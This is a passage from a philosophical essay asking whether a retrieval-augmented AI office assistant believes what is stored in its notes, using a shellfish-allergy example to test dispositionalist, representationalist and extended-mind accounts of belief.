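Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities by training a classifier on the internal activity of 12 models while the models read sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". Average stability was typically about 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical facts. The probability of a statement on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more than more stable beliefs of similar probability when someone challenged the model in conversation.

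The measure supports Schwitzgebel's claim that one number for confidence leaves out a lot. It covers what models learned in training, but one could adapt it to a store by placing each of the assistant's other notes in the context window next to the shellfish note about Maria and counting how many leave the assistant's answer unchanged. The May note about the team would probably lower the score, while a note about printer toner should not. A few thousand toner notes might keep the shellfish note from being retrieved, but this score would not measure that effect.

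## Does a failed retrieval count against the belief or excuse the agent?

Whether the failure counts against the belief depends on why the retrieval failed. If the database was down when the office assistant ordered prawns, the order doesn't count against its believing that Maria is allergic to shellfish. The order does count if the search missed the note because the request used different words. On Schwitzgebel's account, an excused failure doesn't make it less accurate to say that someone holds a belief. So anyone who could excuse all 85 bad project lunches could say that the assistant fully believes Maria is allergic.

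### What counts as an excuse

Tendencies, including those that go with a belief, hold only when other things are equal. As Schwitzgebel points out, traffic in Los Angeles slows down around five o'clock on weekdays, but not on a holiday or after a freak snowstorm. Nobody gives up the generalisation because of these exceptions. Similarly, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he won't offer one to a thirsty guest if he is too stingy, if a gunman forbids it, if speaking would set off a bomb, or if he has just blacked out. None of this is a reason to doubt that he has the belief.

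Now suppose a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none. He understood the question, he isn't lying and nobody is threatening him. We would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise there is beer in the fridge.

Schwitzgebel also mentions weaker excuses, which leave it vague what a person believes. They include distraction, faulty reasoning and ignorance of a related fact. For example, Joe may know that his fridge is packed with Budweiser but not know that Budweiser is a beer.

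Schwitzgebel considers a rule for telling excused failures from real ones, which is that an excused failure seems limited to particular circumstances. If the gunman walked away, Joe would go back to behaving like someone who believes there is beer, and even at gunpoint he may be thinking about it. His unexplained denial, by contrast, suggests that he would go wrong in many other situations too.

But Schwitzgebel doubts that this rule adds anything. We allow exceptions to a generalisation exactly when they don't threaten its overall accuracy, so the rule only restates what "other things being equal" already meant. We still have to judge, case by case, how wide a range of circumstances the failure affects and how much failures in those circumstances matter. He thinks a practised sense of the subject is a better guide to both than any explicit set of rules.

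In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel adds that, as a rough limit, we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. Otherwise we could save any generalisation by excusing every exception.

### Masks and finks

Philosophers have described two ways a disposition can be present without showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the standard examples. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck, because the packing *masks* its fragility. A *fink* removes the disposition instead of blocking it. Suppose a device attached to a live wire detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes the wire dead. No current flows, even though the wire was live until then. Both examples count against the simple view that a thing has a disposition exactly when it would respond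 in the relevant way if tested.

The office assistant could have either problem. Suppose a privacy rule takes effect whenever the assistant opens a supplier's order form. If the rule hides health notes until the form is closed, it masks the assistant's tendency to use the shellfish note. If the rule deletes the note, it is a fink, because it removes that tendency just when the assistant needs the note to order food.

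Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but hardly ever show it, as an objection to accounts that define mental states by behaviour. In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), Schwitzgebel replies by describing a planet whose inhabitants have invented membranes that enclose a sugar cube as soon as it enters water, so that it never dissolves. It would be wrong to conclude from this that solubility is not a disposition to dissolve.

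The packing and the membranes are outside the things they protect, whereas the retriever is part of the agent. Handfield and Bird (2007) argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that this makes a great difference. In their example, if a loud noise makes Saul slip while adding numbers, something outside him has interfered, and he still has the disposition to add correctly. But if he forgets to carry a digit in silence, the cause is in Saul.

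Handfield and Bird argue that a thing doesn't have a disposition if something inside it permanently prevents the disposition from showing. Joon, for instance, is lactose intolerant, but he can drink milk comfortably by mixing in lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. The added enzyme masks his intolerance. Jim's body produces lactase naturally, but nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant too and that his own enzyme masks it. Temporary internal causes may be different. Handfield and Bird are willing to grant, following Michael Fara, that Saul keeps his disposition to add while he is drunk.

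The answer also depends on which object we ascribe the disposition to. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to melt down, even if a safety mechanism is ready to drop boron rods into it, but the whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not. Similarly, someone who considered only the model and the note could treat a bad retriever as outside interference. But the assistant's success rates are those of the whole agent, which includes the retriever.

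Handfield and Bird argue that we need some reason to single out one part of a system. Their argument answers the view that the assistant's knowledge is really in the model and the note, just as one might say that a pocket calculator's processor does the adding and attribute the ten-digit limit to its display. They also point out that an adder without memory may no longer be able to add long numbers at all. Similarly, the assistant would never use the note again without its retriever, whereas removing the packing from a glass allows it to break.

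This argument is not decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who think internal masks and finks are possible. The argument also seems too strict for memory. Nearly everyone has lasting weaknesses of memory and concentration, and it would be odd to conclude that hardly anyone is disposed to remember their own telephone number. It seems safer to treat a permanent internal cause as a strong reason not to excuse a failure, but not as proof that the disposition is missing.

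### Four kinds of failed retrieval

Neither Schwitzgebel nor Handfield and Bird discuss software agents, so the table below extends their tests to the office assistant.

| Why the assistant ignored the allergy | Which requests are affected | Is the cause internal and lasting? | Excused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database was down | All of them, until it comes back | No | Yes |
| The context window was full | Mostly long ones | Sometimes | Unclear |
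| The request was worded unlike the note | Most that don't name Maria | Yes | No |
| It also needed a second note | Those where someone has to work out that she is involved | Sometimes | Unclear |

An outage is the closest thing to a blackout, because everything in the store becomes unavailable together and comes back unchanged. But Joe does nothing while he is unconscious, whereas the assistant might carry on and type "none" in the caterer's allergy box. That would be careless, but it would do the same with every note it has, so the carelessness isn't evidence about this belief in particular. However, if the database went down for maintenance at noon every weekday, just when people order lunch, "it believes Maria is allergic" would be no use to them, and by Schwitzgebel's rough test the excuse should fail.

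A full context window is more like distraction. Suppose the retriever finds the shellfish note, but a caterer's long menu leaves no room for it. If this happens once, it resembles the loud noise that made Saul slip, and the assistant would have used the note if the menu had been shorter. The failure is harder to excuse if other notes push this one out week after week. Deleting those notes would bring the shellfish note back, so they do work like packing material, but they are the assistant's own memories and it keeps adding to them.

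Retrieval failures caused by wording don't fall under the excuse Schwitzgebel allows for linguistic misunderstandings. Joe can't be expected to offer a beer to someone who asks for it in a language he doesn't speak, but the assistant understands the request. If asked, it could explain that prawns are shellfish or that spectacles are glasses, even though its retriever fails to connect the words. The failure also affects many requests, since people can word them in countless ways and many of those that matter to Maria won't include her name. A single order that misspelled her name would be easier to excuse. Ben, who keeps driving to the closed bridge, is a human parallel. The cause of his lapses is in him, and Schwitzgebel doesn't excuse them.

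When the assistant needs a second note, the verdict depends on what went wrong with that note. If nobody told the assistant that Maria had joined the project, it is excused. Schwitzgebel likewise excuses a skater who believes the ice is thin but doesn't warn the others because he can't see them. If the list of members is in the store but the search missed it, the case is more like Joe and his Budweiser. The assistant has a related fact on file but lacks it when it matters. If both notes are in the context window and the assistant still orders prawns, it has failed to reason correctly. Schwitzgebel counts that as a weaker excuse, and it seems very weak here because the step is so short and drawing such conclusions is a large part of believing that someone has an allergy.

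The importance of the failure does little to distinguish these four cases, since any of them could result in Maria being served prawns. It would matter more if we compared a failure to retrieve her allergy with a failure to retrieve her preference for an aisle seat.

### How much the excuses change

Suppose someone investigates the 85 bad project orders and blames 2 on outages, 8 on full context windows, 45 on wording and 30 on a second note (these figures are made up too). Outages would also spoil answers to direct questions about the allergy, and the assistant gets only 2 in 100 of those wrong, so outages can't explain many of the bad orders unless they cluster around lunchtime.

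Since excused failures don't count against the belief at all, the investigator can leave them out and recalculate the success rate.

| Failures excused | Orders that still count | Acts on the note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15% |
| Outages | 98 | 15% |
| Outages, full windows and second notes | 60 | 25% |
| All | 15 | 100% |

Even an investigator who excuses all the unclear cases finds that the assistant acts on the note in only a quarter of the remaining project orders. Excusing the wording failures as well would bring the rate to 100%, but excusing every failure would give the same score to any agent that had used a note even once. Schwitzgebel's limit on excuses is meant to prevent this result.

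### Doing without excuses

Some philosophers would count the outages along with all the other situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Manley and Wasserman on which a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible situations where it is struck. These include situations with packing material, but too few to make a difference. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion of the situations where it is struck.

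This makes sense of the idea that an agent can be more or less disposed to use what it has stored. It also avoids a worry about the phrase "other things being equal". If we can't say which other things must be equal, then "it would break, other things being equal" may mean only that it would break unless it didn't.

The proportion is hard to measure because there are infinitely many possible situations and no agreed way to weight them. The two offices with different mixes of requests raised the same problem. Comparisons are sometimes easier. If a new retriever raised all four of the assistant's success rates, the assistant would be more disposed to use the note however the four kinds of request were weighted. If the retriever raised the success rate for project orders but lowered it for direct questions, the result would depend on the weights.

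Vetter's account is similar, but it defines a disposition by what a thing can do, without tying it to a particular trigger. That suits beliefs quite well, because no single kind of request is the proper test of whether the assistant believes Maria is allergic.

However, two assistants can act on a note in the same proportion of requests and still differ in a way that the excuses reveal. Suppose one assistant's database is down 40% of the time, while another's search misses the note in 40% of requests. The first uses the note for every kind of request when its database is up, but the second keeps getting particular kinds of request wrong.

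### Does it already believe, or is it only disposed to?

Asking whether failures count against a belief assumes that the assistant has that belief between searches, and it might not. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional (or standing) belief from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief.

In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel distinguishes believing something from only being disposed to believe it. A number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But until they have done the sum, most people are only disposed to believe it. By contrast, Cynthia, who knows there are a few beers in her fridge, presumably already believes that there are fewer than 100, even if she has never thought about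 it. Schwitzgebel accepts that the border between believing and being disposed to believe is fuzzy.

An agent that must search before it can answer may or may not already believe the answer. The main reason to say it does is that the search tells it nothing new. When you put your phone in your pocket and take it out an hour later, it is simpler to suppose that you believed all along that it was there than that you lost the belief and formed it again, as Frise points out in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (2018). Similarly, the assistant took in the fact about Maria in March and reads the same sentence again in June. By contrast, someone who works out that 112 isn't divisible by 3 may be reaching that conclusion for the first time.

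Frise also discusses a train passenger who has woken from a nap but hasn't opened his eyes. He is disposed to form many beliefs about the landscape as soon as he looks, but he doesn't have them yet. Dispositionalists can rule out such cases by excluding dispositions that depend on new information from the senses. Whether that also rules out the assistant's case depends on whether the agent is the model alone or the whole system, including its stored notes. A stored note enters the model's context window much as a web page does, but for the whole system the note is old information and only the web page is new.

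On this view, a search can fail even when the agent has the belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, distinguish failures to store something from failures to access it, and point out that access comes in degrees. A person may reach the same stored item easily or with difficulty, and under many conditions or only a few.

People already make this allowance for one another. Rose and Schaffer's *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2012) discusses the example of Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. She is relieved to see the question, but panics when the teacher announces that there is one minute left. Rose and Schaffer argue that she still has the dispositional belief. Because panic is temporary, her case supports excusing an outage more than excusing a retriever that fails every week.

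The opposing argument is that a stored sentence isn't yet a belief, because nothing about it determines whether the agent accepts it. Frise argues that if beliefs are representations, even people have no stored beliefs. Psychologists widely hold that human memory keeps fragments and reconstructs the rest during recall. The mind then judges whether the result comes from experience or imagination, partly by how detailed it is. If the person feels confident enough to accept it, a new belief forms at that moment.

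The part about reconstruction doesn't apply to the shellfish note, which comes back word for word, but the part about acceptance might. Suppose the assistant has also stored the script for a murder-mystery evening in which a character named Oliver is allergic to nuts. If a search returned that line without the title, the assistant might well leave nuts out of a real Oliver's lunch. It doesn't follow that the assistant had believed all along that he was allergic. Frise makes the same kind of point about people, who sometimes mistake things they imagined for things that happened. If being ready to act on a stored item in the right circumstances were enough for belief, people would believe everything they had ever imagined and stored.

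The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf takes a similar view in a comment on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a discussion of whether a notebook can hold someone's beliefs. He thinks a remembered item becomes a belief only when the person endorses it, though he admits he isn't too clear about what endorsing is.

Frise suggests a looser sense of "believe" that would cover most of what people ordinarily count as their stored beliefs. In this sense, someone believes a thing if three conditions hold:

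1. They are disposed to believe it.
2. They are disposed to believe that they believed it before.
3. They are not disposed to think that their most recent attitude to it was anything other than belief.

The napping passenger fails the second condition because he wouldn't think he had already known about the landscape. The assistant would also fail it for a restaurant's opening hours it had just found online for the first time. But if it read the dated shellfish note, it would presumably say it had known about the allergy since March. The conditions therefore separate what the agent has learned from what it could merely look up, although the first leaves open how often the disposition has to show.

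Frise's argument against stored beliefs also applies only if beliefs are representations. If they are clusters of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel holds, then being disposed to accept the note whenever it is retrieved is part of believing its content, and the assistant doesn't need to have accepted it beforehand. On this account, searching for the note is part of how the assistant remembers, and the stronger answer is that it already believes Maria is allergic, at least to the extent that it reliably finds the note.

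The time a search takes doesn't change this. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect people to activate a stored belief faster than they infer a new one, other things being equal, but they accept that recalling an old password can take longer than working out something obvious for the first time. The contrast is sharper in agents, where searching a large store can take minutes, while a good language model can tell almost immediately that 112 isn't divisible by 3.

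Audi's distinction is more useful for the project lunches. No stored note records that the team's food must be free of shellfish, so the assistant has to derive that from the allergy and the list of members, much as a person derives the fact about 112 from its digits. It could therefore believe that Maria is allergic but only be disposed to believe that her team can't have prawns. We would hardly bother to separate the two in a human colleague, because anyone who knew about the allergy and the team would normally see the connection at once. The assistant acts on that connection in only 15 of 100 orders, so even its disposition to form the further belief is weak.

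## Is a stored note the internal vehicle that representationalists require?

If the store counts as part of the agent, the note "Maria is severely allergic to shellfish" is a good candidate for the vehicle of a belief, the item that carries its content. Anyone can open the file and read it, which nobody can do with a representation in a brain. It is less clear that being stored is enough for belief, because most reasons for counting a stored sentence as a belief assume that the agent can access it.

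*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel 2023) includes causal role in its definition of representationalism, so storing a content is not enough for belief. The office assistant has the content on file all year, but the content plays its role for 98 of 100 direct questions about the allergy and only 15 of 100 project lunches.

### Fodor's conditions

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their version of representationalism from Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of representationalism. Fodor held that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if the states it posits have both causal powers and meanings that the world can match or fail to match, and if the generalisations of common-sense psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

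The shellfish note is true if Maria has the allergy and false if she doesn't. It also has causal powers, since deleting it would change what the assistant tells restaurants. The third condition is harder to meet. By common sense, we expect that someone who believes Maria is allergic, wants her to be safe and knows she is coming to lunch won't order prawns.

However, Fodor's condition applies to a kind of state, not to each belief separately, and the generalisations only have to be largely true. If most notes in the store guide the assistant as beliefs should, the shellfish note could be a belief that often fails to guide it. This interpretation is generous, because even a sentence that the assistant never uses again would count as a belief, provided the other sentences in the store guide the assistant as they should.

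### Four theses of the strong form

In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel attributes four theses to what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, the form he associates with Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum.

*Presence* is the thesis that believing something normally requires a representation with that content somewhere in the mind. The exceptions are tacit beliefs, whose contents follow quickly from what is stored. The sentence about Maria is stored word for word, so the only doubt is whether the store is part of the assistant's mind.

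According to *discreteness*, a representation is either there or not there, apart from brief or rare borderline cases. Computer files fit this thesis very well. During the project lunches the note is wholly present, even the 85 times the assistant fails to use it. A representationalist can therefore treat the four success rates as measures of access to the note, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that access comes in degrees.

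*Kinematics* concerns how beliefs cause things. They interact with desires to produce actions, and with one another to produce new beliefs, because of their contents or some structural feature that goes with those contents. While the shellfish note is in the store, it doesn't interact with the assistant's goals. The retriever selects notes by their embeddings, which roughly track what the notes are about, but retrieval involves no inference from the notes. The note can combine with a lunch order and a list of members only when all three are in the context window.

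*Specificity* adds that an action results from activating particular representations and not closely related ones. Someone might avoid prawns because she has stored that Maria is allergic to shellfish, or that Maria can't eat prawns, or that seafood makes Maria ill. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which of these she used. But engineers can check which notes the assistant's retriever returned, then delete one and run the request again.

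If the store is part of the mind, the note satisfies presence and discreteness for as long as the file exists. Kinematics and specificity describe beliefs in use, so they apply to the note only when the assistant retrieves it. None of the four theses sets a minimum for how often the assistant must retrieve it.

### "Their language of thought is English"

Fodor also held that people think in a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine much as words do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents satisfy this hypothesis straightforwardly, because "their language of thought is English". Their main example is the simulated town of 2023, whose inhabitants store their observations and goals as sentences in text files. These sentences have meanings and help cause the inhabitants' behaviour, and an observer can reason from them about that behaviour as one would from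 a person's beliefs and desires.

In their comparison, the language model is like the cerebral cortex, which does most of the processing. The program around the model determines each sentence's role by fixing how the model uses that sentence. For example, one inhabitant's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal to the planning module with a summary of important memories. The inhabitant then invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in the plan.

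Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a declarative sentence in its memory stream with the same content, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence there that begins "You desire that". These rules overlap awkwardly, because "You desire that the party goes well" is itself a declarative sentence. By the first rule, an agent that stores it also believes that it has this desire.

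Representationalists usually treat believing and desiring as two relations to the same representation. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, Fodor's talk of a "belief box" was meant to convey only that. In the memory stream, the wording marks the difference between the two. A stored desire works like a desire only if the model understands the words "You desire that", so the sentence's role depends heavily on the model that reads it.

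Taken literally, the rule for belief covers sentences that the agent never retrieves, because it requires only that the sentence be in the memory stream. An inhabitant that tidied a room months ago would still believe that it had done so, even if it never retrieved the sentence again. But the argument for the rule doesn't support applying it to such sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that stored sentences shape behaviour and come with suitable dispositions, and neither is true of a sentence that is never retrieved. They wanted to show that language agents have beliefs at all, and the sentences that agents do retrieve are enough to show that.

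### Three places to look for the vehicle

A representationalist could locate the vehicle in the store, in the context window or in the model.

On the *store reading*, a sentence in the store is enough. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum come closest to this for people. They hold that what is stored is "literally believed", and that minds store beliefs in the same sense in which computers store representations. If the same applies to the assistant, it has believed since March that Maria is allergic, and went on believing it during all 85 bad lunches. (As psychofunctionalists, who define belief by the workings of human psychology, they might not accept a text file in the first place.)

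They also allow contradictory beliefs, as long as the mind keeps them in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a nearby railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. An assistant with the conflicting notes from March and May could believe both, and act on whichever it retrieved.

On the *window reading*, the sentence counts only while it is in the context window, where it can combine with the request, so the assistant has no standing belief about Maria. Over the 400 requests, it gains and loses the belief at least 263 times. Notes that load at the start of every session would be beliefs that last as long as the session.

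But the window also contains sentences that the assistant doesn't accept, such as a user's joke or a draft it has rejected. And models sometimes fail to use what is in the window, as happened in the 2025 tests of whether they followed a user's stated preferences. A defender of the window reading therefore has to add a condition about what the model does with the sentence.

On the *model reading*, only states of the model itself count as internal vehicles, such as the patterns of activity that arise when it reads the note. The assistant then has no standing belief about Maria, and whether it has a temporary one depends on what happens inside the model. Researchers look for these internal states with classifiers called probes.

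| Situation | Store reading | Window reading | Model reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight, with no requests | Belief | No belief | No belief |
| Direct question, note retrieved and used | Belief | Belief | Belief, if the model enters the right state |
| Project lunch, search misses the note | Belief | No belief | No belief |
| Project lunch, note in view but ignored | Belief | Belief, unless the sentence must also be in use | Probably no belief |

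Whether the vehicle is the stored note or a state of the model depends on what the vehicle is supposed to explain. Any explanation of how the assistant can know in June what a user told it in March has to mention the note, because nothing else connects the two conversations. But the immediate cause of its warning to the restaurant is a state of the model. In people, the brain both retains the information and causes the action, so representationalists have seldom had to choose.

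### Two items the search cannot reach

Suppose a software fault deletes the shellfish note's index entry but leaves the note intact. The retriever finds notes only through the index, so no request brings the note back. An engineer could rebuild the index from the files, and the assistant would then behave as it did before. In a second assistant, a similar fault has deleted both the index entry and the note.

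Until somebody intervenes, the two assistants respond identically to every request. On the window and model readings, neither believes that Maria is allergic. On the store reading, only the first does.

People don't lose a belief every time they fail to recall it, which can make the store reading seem right. In *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, the philosopher Ken Aizawa describes a trivia player who can't come up with the name of the Australian animal that eats eucalyptus leaves, and groans that it is on the tip of her tongue. It is natural to say that she still believes the animal is called a koala. But she knows there is a word to find and would probably recognise it at once, whereas the first assistant has no sign that anything is missing. If someone asked about Maria's diet, it would search, find nothing and carry on.

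The fault is also less serious if the agent can search the text of its files directly, because it would still find the note by searching for "Maria".

The second item is a 200-page caterer's handbook that somebody uploaded to the store. Page 140 contains a line about the kitchen frying its chips in the same oil as its prawns, which matters a great deal to Maria. The software has given the whole handbook one embedding, which mostly reflects its long chapters on contracts and deliveries. A query about delivery contracts would retrieve the handbook, but people don't write such queries when ordering lunch. The index works correctly, and the model has never read the page. Yet by the literal rule about stored sentences, the assistant believes that the chips and prawns are fried in the same oil.

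Under the 2023 scoring rule, some items are out of reach of every query, realistic or not. Of the three parts of the score, each of which runs from 0 to 1, only relevance depends on the query. Call the rescaled recency and importance of one item *r* and *i*, and those of a competing item *r′* and *i′*. The first item can score at most *r* + *i* + 1, while the competitor scores at least *r′* + *i′*. The competitor therefore ranks higher for every possible query if

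$$r' + i' > r + i + 1$$

Suppose an old note about printer toner has the lowest recency in the store, which rescales to 0, and an importance of 2 out of 10, which rescales to 0.11. Its score cannot exceed 1.11. The shellfish note described earlier had a recency of 0.30 and an importance of 0.89, so it scores at least 1.19 even when someone asks about toner. If the store contains enough notes like the shellfish one to fill the context window, the agent cannot retrieve the toner note, whatever anybody asks. Retrieving the other notes also keeps them recent, so the toner note will probably remain irretrievable.

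Representationalism is usually considered the most demanding of the three accounts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the theories in order of how much internal structure they require of an agent, ending with representationalism. But a structural requirement need not constrain behaviour. An agent that stores sentences meets the structural requirement automatically, so on the store reading it can have beliefs that never affect what it does.

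Here a representationalist can be more willing to attribute belief than either Dennett or Schwitzgebel. For Dennett, attributing the belief to the assistant with the missing index entry would not improve predictions, so under his rule of revising downward we should withdraw the attribution. For Schwitzgebel, that assistant lacks almost all the dispositions in the stereotype for the belief, and the intact file is only a reason to expect them to return after a repair.

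A representationalist can avoid this result by requiring that a stored sentence play the right causal role, so that it counts only if the agent can use it. But then they have to decide how easy it must be to retrieve. The shellfish note is easy to retrieve for one kind of request and hard for another, so they must also decide which requests matter and how much. Interpretivists and dispositionalists face the same questions, and finding a specific sentence in a file does not answer them.

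### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) gives the best-known argument that a written record can be a belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and also walks to 53rd Street.

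Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative, that he believed only that the address was in his notebook, because explaining nearly everything he does would then require the same extra step, which they think is pointlessly complex.

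That argument is weaker for the office assistant, because its retriever is less dependable than Otto's notebook. We hardly need to mention the store to explain the 98 correct answers about Maria's allergy, but we do have to mention the search to explain why the assistant warned the restaurant on Tuesday and then ordered prawns for her team on Friday.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto a clear case. The table compares his notebook with the shellfish note and the caterer's handbook.

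| Feature | Otto's notebook | Shellfish note | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | Sometimes, depending on the request | No |
| The information is easily available | Yes | For direct questions, but rarely for project lunches | No |
| He automatically accepts what he finds | Yes | Usually | Probably |
| He consciously accepted it earlier, and it is there for that reason | Yes | Perhaps, if saving the note counts as accepting it | No |

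Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the fourth feature, since people might acquire beliefs without being aware of it. Chalmers adds, in the comments on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, that the four features are not meant as necessary or sufficient conditions. The further a case departs from them, the less clearly it is a case of belief.

Clark and Chalmers also discuss unreliable access. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep, but neither loses the belief. The information needs to be easily available in most relevant situations. If it were often unavailable when it would be useful, Clark and Chalmers say, there might be a problem, because it could not guide action as a belief does. They would also hesitate over someone who struggled to retrieve a memory, with mixed results, or who needed a psychotherapist's help. The assistant with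 the missing index entry is in a similar position, because it needs an engineer's help to retrieve its note.

The shellfish note guides the assistant in about 66% of requests in the office where the four kinds of request are equally common, but in only about 23% in the office that mostly orders project lunches. By this standard, the note is a borderline case in the first office and probably not a belief in the second. Clark and Chalmers accept that some intermediate cases may be indeterminate, or may depend on the standards that apply when someone asks. Their argument is therefore a good reason to treat the store as part of the agent, but it doesn't support treating everything in the store as believed.

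### Objections from inside the head

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that something is part of a mind from the fact that it is connected to one. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is coupled to the muscle but isn't part of it. By the same reasoning, the assistant's constant use of its store would not make the store part of what thinks.

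They propose that cognition involves both particular kinds of causal process and content that does not derive from convention. A white flag means surrender because people have agreed that it does. People can't agree on a meaning for a pattern of firing neurons, because they can't pick out the pattern. The shellfish note seems to get its meaning from convention, as the flag does. Its English words have conventional meanings, and an engineer could replace the sentence with a code and tell the model how to read it.

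In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark says he never claimed that a notebook thinks. A single neuron in the visual system doesn't think either, but it is part of a system that does. The underived content has to belong to the whole process of Otto reading and using an entry, and that process includes his brain.

Clark also imagines Martians with an extra biological memory that stores pictures of text they have seen, which they can retrieve and read later. He thinks we would readily count the stored pictures as part of their minds, even before they read them and even though the text gets its meaning from convention. A scaffolded agent is more like these Martians than like Otto, because its designers built the store and the retriever into it.

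This is a good reply to the objection about conventional meaning, but Clark relies on two further conditions. First, something in the whole system must have content of its own, and in the assistant that would have to be the model. If the model has none, then on Adams and Aizawa's view the assistant believes nothing, retrieved or unretrieved. Second, the stored item must be ready for easy, reliable and automatic use, which the handbook and the note without an index entry are not.

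In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) argues that the first three conditions absurdly imply that Otto already believes the phone number of everyone who is listed, because he can always phone directory assistance, gets a number easily, and accepts what the operator tells him. The fourth condition rules this out, because Otto never accepted those numbers before. But Rupert objects that this condition makes the notebook's status depend on conscious acts inside Otto's head, so it becomes more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook than that it is part of his mind.

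Rupert also points out that one keystroke can create an enormous database whose contents nobody has understood. The caterer's handbook was stored in much the same way. Requiring the agent to have taken in the content would exclude the handbook but keep the shellfish note, which the model wrote after reading what a user had told it. That seems right, and the model needn't be conscious to meet the requirement.

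In a footnote, Rupert criticises the first condition for demanding too much, because people often fail to consider relevant beliefs in their own heads. If people don't meet that standard either, then rarely acting without the note can't be necessary for the office assistant to believe what is stored in it.

He prefers to say that thinkers depend heavily on things around them without those things becoming part of their minds. One of his reasons is that written records don't work like human memory. Someone who tried to follow a conversation by writing notes and leafing through them would ruin it. The assistant doesn't use its store that way, because the current conversation is already in the context window. The window and the store are more like a person's working memory and long-term memory, both of which belong to the person.

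Rupert's other main reason is that theorists should not give up the ordinary boundary of the organism without a clear gain. A software agent has no such boundary to preserve. Someone who draws the line around the model needs a separate argument, since the model could not do the assistant's job without its store.

### Do people have stored beliefs?

Representationalists who accept the store reading assume that people's standing beliefs are stored representations too. Frise bases his argument against stored beliefs on evidence that memory changes information at three stages. When memory first takes in information, it discards most of the detail, extracts the gist and interprets it in light of what it already contains. As the information settles into long-term memory, the mind adds content about the information's general features. At recall, the cue and other recent thoughts alter the information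 again. For instance, people who have studied a list of related words often wrongly remember seeing the word for their common theme.

On this view, between learning a fact and recalling it, a person keeps only the potential to represent it in the right circumstances. Frise denies that this potential is a representation of the fact. Memory also gives people the potential to form thoughts they have never had, and they don't already believe those thoughts. Well-memorised facts may survive unchanged, but he thinks it would be odder for people to have stored beliefs about only those few facts than to have no stored beliefs at all.

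Frise's exception is the normal case in an agent's store, though some alteration still happens. When the model wrote the note, it chose the words and may have dropped details such as which shellfish she reacts to. When it reads the note again, it interprets it alongside whatever else is in the context window. Some systems also rewrite stored memories in the background. But a note that has not been rewritten provides the lasting representation that Frise cannot find in people.

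Frise's other argument, about having to tell experience from imagination at recall, is weaker here because a store can record the source directly, for example by labelling the note "told by a user on 12 March" or keeping facts and fiction in separate folders. The model still has to take account of the label, but much of what a person would have to judge at recall is already recorded. His argument applies in full to a store that mixes facts and fiction without labels.

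If Frise is right about people, a representationalist who accepts the store reading has to say that the office assistant has standing beliefs and its users have none. This counts against the store reading, because Maria's colleagues usually remember her allergy when they order lunch, though they may have to reconstruct it from fragments, whereas the assistant orders prawns despite having the exact sentence on file.

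## Which arguments between the accounts survive when the memory can be read?

Being able to read an agent's store weakens the objections to representationalism that depend on nobody knowing what a mind has stored, but it hardly affects the arguments about what the word "belief" is for. An engineer can list every note in the office assistant's store and log which notes the retriever put in the context window for each request. Nobody can list the model's contents in the same way, so some of the objections to representationalism apply again once the model reads the note "Maria is severely allergic to shellfish".

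Schwitzgebel raises three problems for representationalism: which representation causes a given act, which of many similar beliefs a mind stores, and how a belief can change gradually.

### Which representation caused the act?

Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer from her fridge. She may do so because she believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are probably some cheap bottles in the usual place. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* supposes that such a belief could specify nine features, such as brand, number and location, with ten options for each. That gives a billion candidate beliefs.

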